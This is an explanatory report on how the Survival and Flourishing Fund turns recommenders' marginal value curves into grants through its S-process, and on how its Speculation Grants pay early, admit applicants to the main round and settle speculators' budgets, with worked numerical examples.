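# How the Survival and Flourishing Fund allocates grants: the S-process and Speculation Grants

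## The Fund, its donor and the people who recommend grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises the evaluation of grant applications from charities and companies that hope to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Its recent rounds have centred on research to make artificial intelligence (AI) safe, AI policy, and projects meant to preserve freedom and fairness as AI spreads. SFF held its first listed round at the end of 2019 and recommended $34.33 million in grants in 2025. The donor for the current rounds is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor who co-founded Skype.

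In its general FAQ, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) describes itself as a website that facilitates donations and publishes recommendations. SFF does not pay grants itself. Charities can receive the money through a donor-advised fund, an account at a sponsoring charity from which a donor directs gifts. Companies receive their grants from Survival and Flourishing Corp, a public benefit corporation whose main client is Tallinn. These grants are "non-dilutive", meaning the company gives up no shares in return.

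Any reporting requirements come from the body that pays the grant, and SFF generally does not track what grantees do afterwards. Readers can therefore learn a good deal from its published lists about what evaluators valued at the time, but very little about how the grants turned out.

### The donor and the designers

Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, traces Tallinn's career from the file-sharing program Kazaa through Skype and early cryptocurrency holdings to his investment firm, Metaplanet. Tallinn led early funding rounds in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic, and is now one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. Shapira, who was an evaluator in the 2026 round, enjoys the irony that some of the wealth from building AI funds work to reduce its dangers.

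Tallinn's first priority is the risk that AI causes human extinction, and he publishes guidance on what he would like to fund. Some of the measures he lists would restrain AI development, such as speed limits on the training of large models, liability laws and a global off switch. The others are meant to improve the outcome in case powerful AI arrives anyway, such as hardware that shuts down automatically under set conditions.

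Tallinn and Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, both helped to fund earlier rounds, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund still referred to "Funders" in the plural in 2023. The Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) attributes all $19.01 million recommended in that round to Tallinn.

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*, Tallinn co-developed the procedure with the AI researcher Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong. They called it the S-process, with "S" for "simulation", because evaluators and donors use an app to simulate how the money would flow under different inputs before anyone settles on an amount. They presented it as a method for several funders to delegate their giving together, but at SFF it now serves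 a single donor, which is a simpler case.

In 2026 Habryka's team opened Lightcone Commons, a platform separate from SFF where any large donor can use a version of the S-process. The team says its earlier software helped distribute over $100 million through SFF and a related programme, Lightspeed Grants.

### Four roles

A *funder* is a donor who decides how much money flows through each evaluator and has the final say over the grants. Tallinn may therefore decline to make a recommended grant, or fund an applicant that the process as a whole did not endorse.

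The organisers, in consultation with the funder, invite *recommenders* to evaluate applications for one round. There were twelve in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names the nine who agreed to be identified, including Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI policy researcher Irene Solaiman and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

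A *speculator* can approve small grants from a standing budget without waiting for a round to finish. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the speculators, who may stay anonymous. According to Shapira, there are about 40 speculators, with individual budgets of around $250,000.

The *applicant* is a charity, a company, or a project that a charity hosts. SFF can recommend money to charities in most countries, except those the United States treats as adversaries. It can also recommend money to companies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, and to companies elsewhere under stricter conditions. A researcher working alone needs a fiscal sponsor, a charity that agrees to receive the money. In 2025, for example, SFF recommended $258,000 for research led by John Wentworth, with Lightcone Infrastructure as the receiving charity.

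These roles overlap, as expected in a small field. Shapira's list of speculators includes Soares and Mowshowitz, who were both recommenders in 2025, and Critch and Habryka, who helped design the system. Habryka's organisation also applies for grants and received a recommendation for $1.31 million in the 2025 round.

Recommenders give each applicant a *marginal value curve*, which shows how much the next dollar to that applicant is worth, given what it has already received. The first $100,000 may keep a two-person research group alive, while the tenth $100,000 only adds to its reserves. Long before that point, the money might do more good at an organisation that the recommender thinks less of overall. SFF's software computes grant amounts from all the recommenders' curves.

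### A round from application to payment

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) accepts applications all year through one online form. For 2026, it planned a Main Round and three smaller theme rounds, each with its own deadline.

| 2026 round | Applications due | Last day for a qualifying Speculation Grant | Recommendations expected | Payment expected | Planned money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Round | April 22 | May 6 | September 2026 | Before the end of 2026 | $14–28 million |
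| Climate change | June 10 | June 24 | By the end of November 2026 | Before the end of March 2027 | $2–4 million |
| Animal welfare | June 24 | July 8 | By the end of November 2026 | Before the end of March 2027 | $2–4 million |
| Human self-enhancement and empowerment | July 8 | July 22 | By the end of November 2026 | Before the end of March 2027 | $2–4 million |

Applicants who submit the form also request a Speculation Grant, an early grant that one speculator can approve and that guarantees a place in the round. If the approval comes more than two weeks after the deadline, the applicant keeps the grant but enters the following round instead. Recommenders can also add applications directly, but over 95% of the applications they evaluated in past rounds had a Speculation Grant.

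Next, the recommenders must at least skim every application that has a Speculation Grant, and they choose which ones to study closely. Over several meetings they compare views and revise their curves, and SFF accepts no changes after the last meeting. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that recommenders in the latest round had more than 200 applications left after the speculators' filter and a nominal time commitment of 30 hours. He has taken part four times, and the only change he notes to the core process since his first round in 2021 is an added preliminary evaluation.

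The cycle takes six to eight months from the opening announcement to the recommendations. Speculation Grants are faster, and most organisations receive the money within a month of approval. Checks by a donor-advised fund can add one to three months for a charity, and background checks on a company can take as long. Only applicants recommended for a grant can get feedback, so the others do not learn whether any recommender favoured them.

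### Tracks and theme rounds

Within the Main Round, SFF divides the recommenders into *tracks*, groups with their own brief and budget. For 2026, it planned six recommenders and $10–20 million for the Main Track, which covers anything that bears on survival and flourishing. It planned three recommenders and $2–4 million for each of the other two, the Freedom Track and the Fairness Track. The Freedom Track covers work to prevent AI from concentrating authority in governments, companies or anywhere else, and to protect liberties such as speech and privacy. The Fairness Track covers work to use AI to empower people who have little power now, and to resist monopoly over the technology.

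An applicant can flag its application for a specialised track, but all twelve recommenders may evaluate every eligible application. In 2025, recommenders worked across tracks so often that the Survival and Flourishing Fund called its per-track figures less meaningful.

The theme rounds, new in 2026, each have their own recommenders, who have relevant expertise and see only the applications for their theme. Tallinn funds all the theme rounds. SFF says they are meant to reach organisations that past rounds would probably have passed over, and it partly explains the climate change and animal welfare rounds this way. The self-enhancement round supports research on improving human abilities, especially intelligence, so that people can keep pace with AI. The same speculators serve all the rounds, and they can move an application from the Main Round to a theme round where it seems to have a better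 chance.

### How much money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives a total for each round through 2024. The table below shows these totals summed by year, with the last row taken from the 2025 announcement.

| Year | Total, in millions | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.0 | One, in the fourth quarter |
| 2020 | $5.4 | Two |
| 2021 | $19.4 | Two |
| 2022 | $18.1 | Two |
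| 2023 | $42.3 | Two, including $9.6 million from Lightspeed Grants |
| 2024 | $24.0 | One general round, and one of $4.1 million for hardware that could help to enforce rules on AI |
| 2025 | $34.9 | One |

The total is about $146 million. 2023 is the largest year only because it includes Lightspeed Grants, which Tallinn asked SFF to include in its announcement. Without them, the 2023 total is $32.7 million and 2025 is the largest year so far.

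The 2025 figure combines $34.33 million in recommendations with $0.59 million that speculators had already paid out beyond what the round went on to recommend. Of the $34.33 million, $9.71 million is in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money from other donors. Grantees could therefore receive a good deal less than the headline figure.

SFF estimated that it would distribute $20–40 million across all rounds and tracks in 2026. Every round since the second half of 2022 has exceeded the top of its announced range, although one of the 2023 totals did so only with the Lightspeed money included. Shapira told prospective applicants that each of the dozen recommenders in 2026 would direct roughly $3–4 million. That would total $36–48 million from the Main Round alone, for which SFF planned $14–28 million. Shapira's figure comes from a promotional post and may be loose.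 But the 2025 round, estimated at $10–20 million, worked out at nearly $3 million per recommender, and Mowshowitz writes that more funds were available in 2026, so exceeding the estimate again would fit the recent pattern.

### What the Fund says it favours

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) 2025 announcement, the S-process tends to favour applicants that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund", and does not require every recommender to share the excitement. SFF used the same wording in 2022. The 2025 announcement adds that the resulting list does not especially represent the group's average opinion, whereas grant panels commonly fund the applications with the best average scores. This aim fits the FAQ's description of the process as "hits-based giving", a strategy that accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes. SFF also encourages rejected applicants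 to try again, because different recommenders may see them differently.

Still, this is the organisers' own account of their intentions, and parts of the procedure could work against them. Recommenders talk to one another and adjust their curves, which might moderate unusual opinions before they enter the software. In 2025 SFF also ran a Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated participant that allocates money by the average of everyone's curves. An enthusiastic recommender can also direct only as much money as the funder allows.

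In this report, *conviction* means that one or a few evaluators bring about a grant because they value the applicant far more than the others do, and *consensus* means that a grant follows a valuation most evaluators share. SFF claims that its process favors conviction. Testing that claim requires finding out whether one recommender out of twelve can in practice get an applicant funded without the others' support, and how much of the money is granted this way.

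## How recommenders' value curves become grant amounts

SFF's software turns the recommenders' marginal value curves into grants by distributing the budget in small increments. Each increment goes to whichever applicant the recommender directing it values most at that moment. Each applicant's final grant depends on all the recommenders' curves and on how much money the funder assigns to each recommender.

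### Drawing a curve

In the 2021 version of the app, a recommender set three numbers for each applicant. The first was the *first-dollar value*, the worth of the very first dollar. The second was the amount of money at which a further dollar would do no good at all. The third bent the line between those two points. A recommender who left the bend alone got a straight line:

v(x) = a(1 − x/b)

Here x is the money the applicant has already received, v(x) is the value of the next dollar, a is the value of the first dollar, and b is the amount at which the value reaches zero. With a = 10 and b = $100,000, the first dollar is worth 10, the dollar after $50,000 is worth 5, and the dollar after $90,000 is worth 1. The units are meaningful only within one recommender's list, where a 10 is twice as good as a 5.

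Recommenders can bend the curve when a straight line would be misleading. If a group needs $100,000 for two salaries and has only minor uses for more, its curve should stay high until about $100,000 and then drop. If an applicant has one cheap, excellent plan and several weaker ones, its curve should fall fast and then flatten.

If the value curves are straight lines and the budget runs out when the best remaining dollars are worth L, an applicant whose first-dollar value a is higher than L receives b(1 − L/a). If L is 2.5, an applicant with a = 5 receives half of b, and one with a = 10 receives three quarters of b. Doubling a from 5 to 10 therefore raises the grant by half, while doubling b doubles it. So for an applicant that a recommender already likes, a credible plan for spending more money increases the grant more than extra enthusiasm does. Enthusiasm matters more near the cut-off,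 where raising a from 3 to 6 lifts the grant from a sixth of b to more than half.

The app does not accept a curve that rises. In 2021 the developers planned to let recommenders draw any curve that obeyed this rule instead of choosing three numbers, and a later description of the interface has them doing so. The rule keeps the calculation simple because an applicant's next dollar is never worth more than its last, so the software never has to look ahead. But it also prevents recommenders from properly describing a project with a large fixed cost. If a laboratory needs a $300,000 machine, the first $200,000 may be nearly useless without the rest. A recommender can spread the machine's value evenly over the $300,000, but then the money may run out partway.

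### Passing the money down

The funder draws the same kind of curve for each recommender, showing how much it is worth to let that person direct one more dollar. The calculation then repeats a short cycle:

1. The funder passes $1,000 to the recommender whose curve currently stands highest.
2. That recommender passes it to the applicant with the highest remaining value on the recommender's own curves.
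3. The software adds $1,000 to the applicant's total and to the sum that the recommender has directed, and moves along all the curves accordingly.

The cycle ends when the budget is gone. The third step turns a dozen private opinions into one plan, because a grant from any recommender lowers the value of further funding to that applicant for all of them. If others have already given a recommender's favourite so much that more money would do little, that recommender's share goes to the next applicant on their list. A recommender can therefore end up funding mostly second and third choices. When the published tables credit a sum to a group of recommenders, they show who paid, which is only a rough guide to who favoured the applicant.

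Accounts of the 2021 rounds disagree about the first step. In one version, the recommenders took turns directing $1,000 at a time. In the other, the software followed the funder's curves, as described above. Both methods give the same result if the funder draws the same falling curve for every recommender, because each $1,000 puts one recommender slightly lower on the curve than the rest, and another goes next. The results differ if the funder trusts some recommenders more. Even in the accounts that describe turn-taking, the funders decided how much each recommender could direct. In the second round of 2021, the recommender who directed the most money had about twice as much as the one who directed the least, excluding money returned to the funders.

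In its announcement for the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund still described an algorithm that takes turns "distributing funding recommendations from each Recommender in succession", and it also mentioned the funders' own curves. Its 2024 description kept the curves but dropped the turns. This looks more like a change of wording than of method, since Mowshowitz reports no change in method and still describes turns when he explains how the S-process works on Lightcone Commons.

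The funder's preferences matter in practice. In 2025, the three Freedom Track recommenders directed an average of $4.7 million each, the six in the Main Track $2.5 million, and the three in the Fairness Track $0.6 million, based on totals published by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Figures for individual recommenders are not public.

On Habryka's platform, by contrast, participants who want to fund the same thing split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away, according to its launch post, *Lightcone Commons* (2026). For a $40,000 project, a donor with $300,000 to give would pay $30,000 and a donor with $100,000 would pay $10,000. The split matters a good deal when the money belongs to different people. At SFF all of it now comes from Tallinn, so the split among recommenders affects him only through what each of them has left to spend on other things.

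### Why the scale of the numbers does not matter

If a recommender multiplies every value on their list by 100, or by any other positive number, the grants stay exactly the same. A first-dollar value of 10 becomes 1,000 and a value of 6 becomes 600, but the order of the values doesn't change. The recommender's software stand-in allocates each $1,000 to the applicant with the highest remaining value, so each $1,000 goes to the same applicant as before. The total that reaches the recommender is also unchanged, because it depends on the funder's curves.

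A recommender therefore gains nothing by scaling up all their numbers. Raising a single applicant's curve does change the outcome, because it alters the order within the list and takes money from the recommender's other choices. The calculation doesn't require one recommender's 10 to mean the same as another's, but it also can't reflect differences in their enthusiasm for the whole field. Someone who thinks every applicant is mediocre spends the same share as someone who thinks they are all superb, unless they have the option of spending less.

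### Drafts, disagreements and recusals

The first run of the simulation produces a draft for recommenders to discuss at their meetings. In 2023 they chose discussion topics by approval voting, in which each person marks every topic they want covered and the topics with the most marks come first. The app shows a matrix of the sharpest disagreements and a flow chart that traces money from the funder through each recommender to the applicants. Because the funder may still change how much each person directs, recommenders have to make lists that work across a wide range of budgets, including amounts they never expect to control.

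At the start, recommenders declare their conflicts of interest with applicants, and the other recommenders vote on whether to recuse them. In 2021, a recused recommender could answer questions about the applicant but could not join the wider discussion or direct money to it. Any one of the remaining recommenders can still fund the applicant, whereas on a panel that averages scores, losing a strong supporter could lead to an application's rejection.

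### One enthusiast among six

A small invented example shows how much it matters to keep the recommenders' curves separate. Six recommenders split a $200,000 budget equally, so each directs about $33,300. Of the three applicants, all six recommenders value C, five value O, and only the sixth values U. All the curves are straight lines.

| Applicant | Recommenders 1 to 5 | Recommender 6 |
|---|---|---|
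| C | a = 6, b = $200,000 | a = 6, b = $200,000 |
| O | a = 5, b = $100,000 | No value |
| U | No value | a = 10, b = $100,000 |

The sixth recommender's first $1,000 goes to U, where a dollar is worth 10, compared with 6 for C. Even after $33,300, the next dollar to U is worth about 6.7, still more than C's starting value of 6, so the sixth recommender's whole share goes to U.

The other five start with C. Once C has received about $33,300, its next dollar is worth 5, the same as O's first. They then split their money between the two to keep the value of the next dollar equal, giving C about $5 for every $3 to O. When their $166,700 runs out, C has about $117,000, O has $50,000, and the next dollar to either is worth 2.5.

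Now suppose the same $200,000 is allocated using the average of the six curves. C's first-dollar value stays at 6, because everyone agrees on it. O's drops to about 4.2 because one of the six values is zero, and U's drops to about 1.7 because five are. The money runs out when the value of another dollar to either C or O has fallen to about 1.74. U gets nothing, because its first dollar is worth slightly less than that.

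| Applicant | Each recommender spends a separate share | The average curve decides |
|---|---|---|
| C | $117,000 | $142,000 |
| O | $50,000 | $58,000 |
| U | $33,000 | $0 |

U narrowly misses out under the average. It would start to receive money once the budget passed about $204,400, and would then get about half of every further dollar because its average curve falls so slowly.

Under separate allocation, the size of U's grant depends on the funder. If the funder doubled the sixth recommender's share and kept the total at $200,000, U's grant would double to about $67,000. A recommender who values an applicant highly will fund it first, but the funder's curves determine how much money that recommender has to allocate.

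### The Synthetic Mean Recommender

In 2024 SFF added the Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated participant that receives a share of the money alongside the other recommenders. It allocates its share by the same rules as they do, but uses the average of their value curves. In 2025 it directed about a tenth of the total.

Averaging makes the scale of each recommender's numbers matter again. If the sixth recommender in the example doubled every number on their list, separate allocation would not change, but the plain average would give U about $27,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund therefore weights the curves so that each recommender has "an equal amount of influence", though its announcement does not give the formula. One simple method would be to rescale the lists so that they all have the same highest number. In the example, that would cut U's average first-dollar value from 1.7 to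 1.0, and U would still receive nothing.

An applicant that no recommender ranks first can also come first on the average curve. Suppose two recommenders each value the first dollar to their own favourite at 10, to the other's favourite at 0, and to a shared second choice at 7. If they spend separately, each funds their own favourite first. On the average curve, the favourites score 5 each and the second choice scores 7, so it is funded first. In 2024 three applicants, Pour Demain, The Future Society and History Lab, received recommendations only from the Synthetic Mean Recommender. They may have been widely liked second choices, or a human recommender might have funded them if the simulated one had not done so first.

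Suppose the example gains a simulated seventh member, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, and the money is split into seven equal shares of about $28,600. The simulated member spends its whole share on C, and the five recommenders who like both C and O respond by moving some of their own money to O. C ends up with $119,600 and O with $51,800. U gets about $28,600, a little under $5,000 less than before, only because the sixth recommender's share is smaller. A modest share for the simulated member therefore weakens the effect of one recommender's strong preference without overriding it. The larger the share the funder gives the simulated member, the closer the results come to those of a panel that pools its scores.

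In a 2026 conversation published by Austin Chen, who runs an incubator for software projects, Habryka says that every round has included an AI recommender. SFF's tables for 2024 and 2025 have no separate column for an AI recommender, so it is unclear whether one has ever directed money.

### Keeping money back

Recommenders in 2021 could also give money to *hold*, a virtual applicant that represented saving money for later rounds. They drew a curve for hold as they did for any charity, and any money it received went back to the funders. This let recommenders indicate that the remaining applications were not good enough.

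Suppose the first five recommenders in the example value hold at a constant 3. They stop funding C at $100,000 and O at $40,000, where the next dollar to either is worth 3, and return the remaining $26,700. The sixth recommender's grant to U doesn't change. Hold therefore sets a minimum marginal value for each recommender separately, so a cautious majority cannot use it to block a grant that one recommender strongly favors.

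This mattered a lot in the second round of 2021, when money was plentiful relative to good applications. Any one recommender, given the whole budget, would have returned a substantial part of it, but together they found uses for almost all of it because each knew of worthwhile applicants that others had passed over. By 2026 money was scarcer relative to good applications, and Mowshowitz would have liked his choices to receive far more than the round had available.

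### The funder moves last

After the recommenders lock their curves, the funder can still change how much money each of them directs. Habryka told Chen that the funder has a final slider for the total, and can compare the grants that would result from giving nothing, one million dollars or two million to see what each extra million would fund. SFF has published a recorded talk on the method, and Habryka says there is now a demo app for trying it.

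He gives two reasons for this order. First, a donor who sees the grants before committing any money needs less trust in the people running the process. Lightcone Commons also lets its donors see the grants before they commit. Second, recommenders might try to game the system, for example by giving a popular applicant a low value because they expect others to fund it. A funder who reads their reasoning and decides last can spot this and send less money through them.

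The drawback is that recommenders' influence remains provisional until the end. In 2024 and 2025, Tallinn could also make final adjustments to the grant amounts themselves. SFF does not publish the amounts before adjustment, so outsiders cannot tell how far the final list differs from the simulation. One difference is on record from 2023, outside the usual procedure. Tallinn gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before the round ended, and that grant stood even though the process later recommended $223,000.

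### Matching pledges

Since 2025, applicants have been able to take some of their grant as a *matching pledge*, which Tallinn pays only as other donors contribute. The software raises the recommenders' value curves for applicants who do this.

The applicant chooses how much it wants first as an ordinary grant, how much outside money it hopes to raise, a deadline, and a matching rate between 0.25 and 4, which is the number of dollars Tallinn pays for each dollar from other donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* gives the example of an institute that asks for $35,000 as an ordinary grant and hopes to raise $50,000 at a rate of 2, so its pledge can be at most $100,000. If the round recommends $100,000, the institute gets $35,000 outright and a pledge of $65,000. If the round recommends $250,000, the pledge reaches its maximum and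 the other $150,000 is an ordinary grant.

To calculate the boost, the software first runs the whole allocation without matching. It then uses the recommenders' curves to value each applicant's resulting grant, first alone and then together with the outside money the pledge should bring in. The second value divided by the first is the applicant's *leverage multiplier*. The software multiplies every recommender's curve for the applicant by this number and runs the allocation again.

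Suppose an applicant with a = 10 and b = $400,000 would receive $40,000 in the first run, takes the whole sum as a pledge, and raises enough to claim all of it. At a rate of 4, it needs $10,000 from other donors, and the multiplier is about 1.2. At a rate of 1, it needs $40,000, and the multiplier is about 1.9. At a rate of 0.25, it needs $160,000, and the multiplier is about 3.9, so its first-dollar value in the second run is 39 instead of 10. SFF's software also accounts for the share of the pledge that the applicant is expected to claim, which would lower these figures.

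Fundraising prospects can thus outweigh large differences in how recommenders judge the work. The boost has no effect on a recommender whose curve is at zero, because the curve stays at zero. It also cannot increase a grant whose only supporter has no money left. In the six-person example, U already receives the sixth recommender's entire share, so a higher curve would not increase its grant. A multiplier of 1.9 for O, however, would raise its grant from $50,000 to about $68,000, at C's expense.

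Of the 29 applicants with pledges in 2025, 22 chose a rate of 1. Four chose 0.25, including the research organisation FAR AI, which would have to raise about $2.9 million to claim its full $719,000.

The multiplier probably overstates the effect of pledges, because some of the donations counted would have come anyway. A donation counts if it arrives between the announcement and the deadline, even if the donor had planned it beforehand or never heard of the match. SFF excludes money from Tallinn and from organisations he funds, and applicants can also exclude particular donors, which helps if they want the pledge to attract new ones.

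### What more money would have bought

Because the curves extend past the point where the money ran out, SFF can calculate what a larger budget would have funded. It published these calculations for other donors in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), which covers budget increases of $5 million and $15 million.

For the first $5 million, the software continued along Tallinn's existing curves for the recommenders. Those curves ended there, so SFF divided the next $10 million among the recommenders in proportion to his preferences in the round. It listed an applicant only if the additional amount was at least $100,000 or at least a tenth of the applicant's original request. The list's 55 entries total $4.85 million in the smaller scenario and $14.22 million in the larger one.

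Some applicants absent from the published recommendations would have received part of the first $5 million, including the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence ($360,000) and Manifold for Charity ($580,000). A zero in the main results can therefore mean that an applicant fell just below the cut-off, much as U did under the average curve.

Some entries also grow much more than others under the larger budget. Model Evaluation and Threat Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, goes from $220,000 to $1.21 million. The forecasting platform Metaculus goes only from $90,000 to $100,000, which suggests that the recommenders willing to fund it saw little value in giving it more.

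The figures for the extra $15 million are less reliable because they depend on an assumption about how Tallinn would have divided the last $10 million, and on parts of the curves that recommenders had less reason to check. In 2021, at least, recommenders spent the later part of the round on choices that could plausibly change the actual grants, and gave little thought to the rest.

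## How Speculation Grants pay early and open the main round

The S-process takes at least half a year, and recommenders can only value the applicants they look at. Speculation Grants address both limits by paying some applicants early and admitting them to the round. The early grant is later evaluated in the round, and the result raises or lowers the budget of the speculator who made it.

### From $4 million to $20 million

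SFF started the programme in 2022 with about 20 volunteers and roughly $4 million from Tallinn, according to its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. That averages about $200,000 each, which matches the budget of one early speculator, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*, posted on his blog that January, Aaronson (2022) gave readers a week to pitch charities to him, in as little as a paragraph. He would then promise a charity part of his budget, provided it sent SFF a full application, nothing unexpected disqualified it, and no other speculator funded it first.

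SFF let Scott Aaronson choose any registered charities in the United States or the United Kingdom. He planned to avoid AI risk because other speculators already covered it. He received about 20 proposals, and later reported in *Win a $250,000 Scott Aaronson Grant for Advanced Precollege STEM Education!* that he split the money among groups that offer extra mathematics and science teaching.

The early grants are therefore an odd mix for a fund concerned with humanity's survival. They include $30,000 for the Eugene Math Circle and $340,000, in two grants, for the Language Model Safety Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund warned readers that Speculation Grants might not fit its long-term vision, because individuals choose them without a committee to represent the fund's values.

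According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, by February 2025 about 40 speculators had some $20 million between them, with an average budget of around $500,000 and a typical one of $400,000. A few speculators presumably had much more than the rest. Shapira's figure of about $250,000 each in 2026 would make the total only $10 million if there were still about 40 speculators. Both figures could be right, since budgets fall as speculators approve grants and recover only after a round.

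A speculator's budget is an entry in SFF's spreadsheet that records how far SFF plans to follow that person's suggestions. SFF describes this plan as non-binding, and speculators never hold the money.

### One person's approval

SFF expects speculators to tell one another about their decisions, but they don't need anyone else's agreement. They are supposed to balance SFF's mission, Tallinn's priorities and their own reasons for thinking a grant is good.

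An approval can in principle come a week after the request, but speculators have no deadline for answering. The Survival and Flourishing Fund tells applicants that most hear back within a few weeks to a month. Applicants for early money fill in the same full form as everyone else, because the main round will evaluate them afterwards.

Speculators may also wait on purpose during the two weeks after the application deadline to see who else has applied. A request has a better chance while a round is open, partly because the speculator's budget will recover sooner. An approval that misses the cut-off reduces the budget until the following round settles it. SFF advises applicants who miss out to apply again after the round, since speculators are more likely to notice a new application than an old one.

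### How the round counts an early grant

An early grant counts towards whatever the round later recommends. If an applicant has received Y in Speculation Grants and the round recommends a total of Z, SFF recommends a further payment of

max(0, Z − Y)

An applicant ends up with the larger of its Speculation Grant and the main round's recommendation. In 2025, for example, AI Lab Watch had a Speculation Grant of $170,000 and a recommendation for $371,000, so $201,000 remained to be paid. The Secure AI Project had already been awarded $520,000 when the round recommended $383,000, so it kept the $520,000 and got nothing more.

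An early grant increases an applicant's total only if the main round recommends less than the speculator granted. Otherwise, it only changes when the money arrives. In 2025, the $0.59 million that speculators paid beyond the round's recommendations went to seven applicants on the published list, including the Secure AI Project. They don't owe this surplus, because SFF does not carry the deduction forward to later rounds.

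Accepting a Speculation Grant therefore doesn't cost an applicant any money from that round. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund warns that if the grant is rated poorly in the round, the reputations of both the applicant and the speculator can suffer.

### Admission to the main round

A Speculation Grant of any size guarantees the applicant a place in the main round, which matters more to many applicants than the early money. Even those who don't urgently need money therefore have a strong reason to want one. In 2025 the research group Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems received a $20,000 Speculation Grant and then a recommendation for $1.01 million in the main round.

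The guarantee means that recommenders will skim an application, though they may not study it closely. In 2026, they had to skim about 200 applications and form an opinion on 50.

The other way into the main round is *whitelisting*, in which a recommender adds an application directly. The recommender can choose any application submitted in time for that round, but not a late one or one left over from an earlier round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says this is rare.

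Nearly all whitelisted applications seem to end in a recommendation. Six of the 88 entries in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 table show no Speculation Grant, including $600,000 for the Civic AI Security Program, and recommenders presumably whitelisted these six. There were about 120 proposals that year. If over 95% of them held a Speculation Grant, as in past rounds generally, at most about six did not, which matches the number recommended without one. This is only a rough calculation, because the percentage covers several rounds. But the result makes sense, since a recommender who bothers to whitelist an applicant probably already wants to fund it.

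An application needs only one supporter among about 40 speculators and a dozen recommenders to enter the main round, even if most of them are unimpressed. But Tallinn and SFF select all of these people, so an application that appeals to none of them goes no further.

### What "over 95%" measures

The application form automatically requests a Speculation Grant, but a speculator still has to approve it. The grant-search site Granted AI wrongly describes the grants as "awarded automatically to over 95% of applicants", which may mislead some applicants about how easy they are to get. The 95% is the share of *evaluated* applications that held a Speculation Grant.

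Suppose 1,000 organisations apply, speculators approve 190 of them, and recommenders whitelist another ten. The recommenders then evaluate 200 applications, 95% of which have a Speculation Grant, even though speculators approved only 19% of the requests. If only 200 organisations had applied and speculators had approved 190, the published figure would still be 95%. The figure therefore shows how few applicants enter the main round by another route, but it can't be used to estimate an applicant's chance of approval.

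### Settling an impact future

When a speculator approves a grant, SFF subtracts the amount from the speculator's budget and notes that the grant will count against the next recommendation. SFF also records an *impact future*, which adds an amount to the speculator's budget that depends on how the next round values the grant. The name comes from financial futures, contracts whose payoff depends on a later price.

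The Survival and Flourishing Fund explains settlement with an invented speculator, Alice. She has a budget of $200,000 and approves $50,000 for the Beta Institute, which leaves her with $150,000. After the round, settlement takes five steps:

1. SFF runs the simulator in an "evaluation mode" to value Alice's grant. The most valuable dollar that Tallinn grants in the round counts as 1, and no dollar can count for more. On this scale, the $50,000 is worth 33,000 "first dollars", or 0.66 per dollar on average.
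2. SFF adds up the values of all the Speculation Grants it is settling.
3. Tallinn chooses a settlement budget, the total amount to put back into speculators' budgets. He can also let the S-process choose it.
4. SFF divides the settlement budget by the total value from step 2. The result is the normalising factor, which is 3 in the example.
5. SFF multiplies the value of each grant by this factor. Alice gets 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, and her new budget is $150,000 + $99,000 = $249,000.

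SFF doesn't say where the 0.66 comes from, but a straight value curve can produce it. Suppose the Beta Institute's first dollar is worth 0.72 times as much as the round's best dollar, and the value falls steadily to zero at $300,000. The dollar after $50,000 is then worth 0.60, and the average over the first $50,000 is 0.66.

Unlike the ordinary run, the evaluation run omits hold, any discount factor that Tallinn has set, and other funders. Omitting hold means that a Speculation Grant is not marked down because recommenders would rather have kept the money for later. Leaving out other funders had little effect while Tallinn was the only donor, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's published recommendations for 2026 list Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, alongside him for some grants.

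It is less clear how the simulator combines the valuations of recommenders who disagree. SFF says it uses their value functions together with Tallinn's, but the explanation includes no formula for combining them. Suppose one recommender values the Beta Institute highly and the other eleven see no value in it. Alice would do much better if the simulator counted the first recommender's valuation in full than if it averaged all twelve.

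#### When the speculator is also a recommender

Five of the nine publicly named recommenders in 2025 were also on that year's public list of speculators. If Alice were a recommender too, SFF would delete her values when evaluating her own grant, so she couldn't raise her budget by praising her own choice.

As described, the rule has two gaps. First, Alice's values still count when SFF evaluates other speculators' grants. All the grants share one settlement budget, so she could gain by undervaluing theirs, although her fellow recommenders and Tallinn might notice. Second, the rule applies only to settlement, so in the round itself Alice could direct money to an applicant she had admitted as a speculator, unless the separate conflict-of-interest rules prevented it.

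### When a grant pays for itself

Let Y be the size of a grant, f its average value per dollar in the evaluation run, and k the normalising factor. The speculator's budget first falls by Y and later rises by kfY, so the net change is

Y(kf − 1)

The grant breaks even when f = 1/k, so with k = 3, each dollar has to be worth at least a third of the round's best dollar. Alice's dollars were worth 0.66 of the best dollar, so each one she spent brought back $1.98.

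Speculators can't know k in advance, because it depends on everyone's grants and on Tallinn's choice. Let G be the total of all the Speculation Grants under evaluation, m their average value per dollar, and B the settlement budget. Their total value is then mG, so k = B/(mG), and the break-even condition becomes

f = m × G/B

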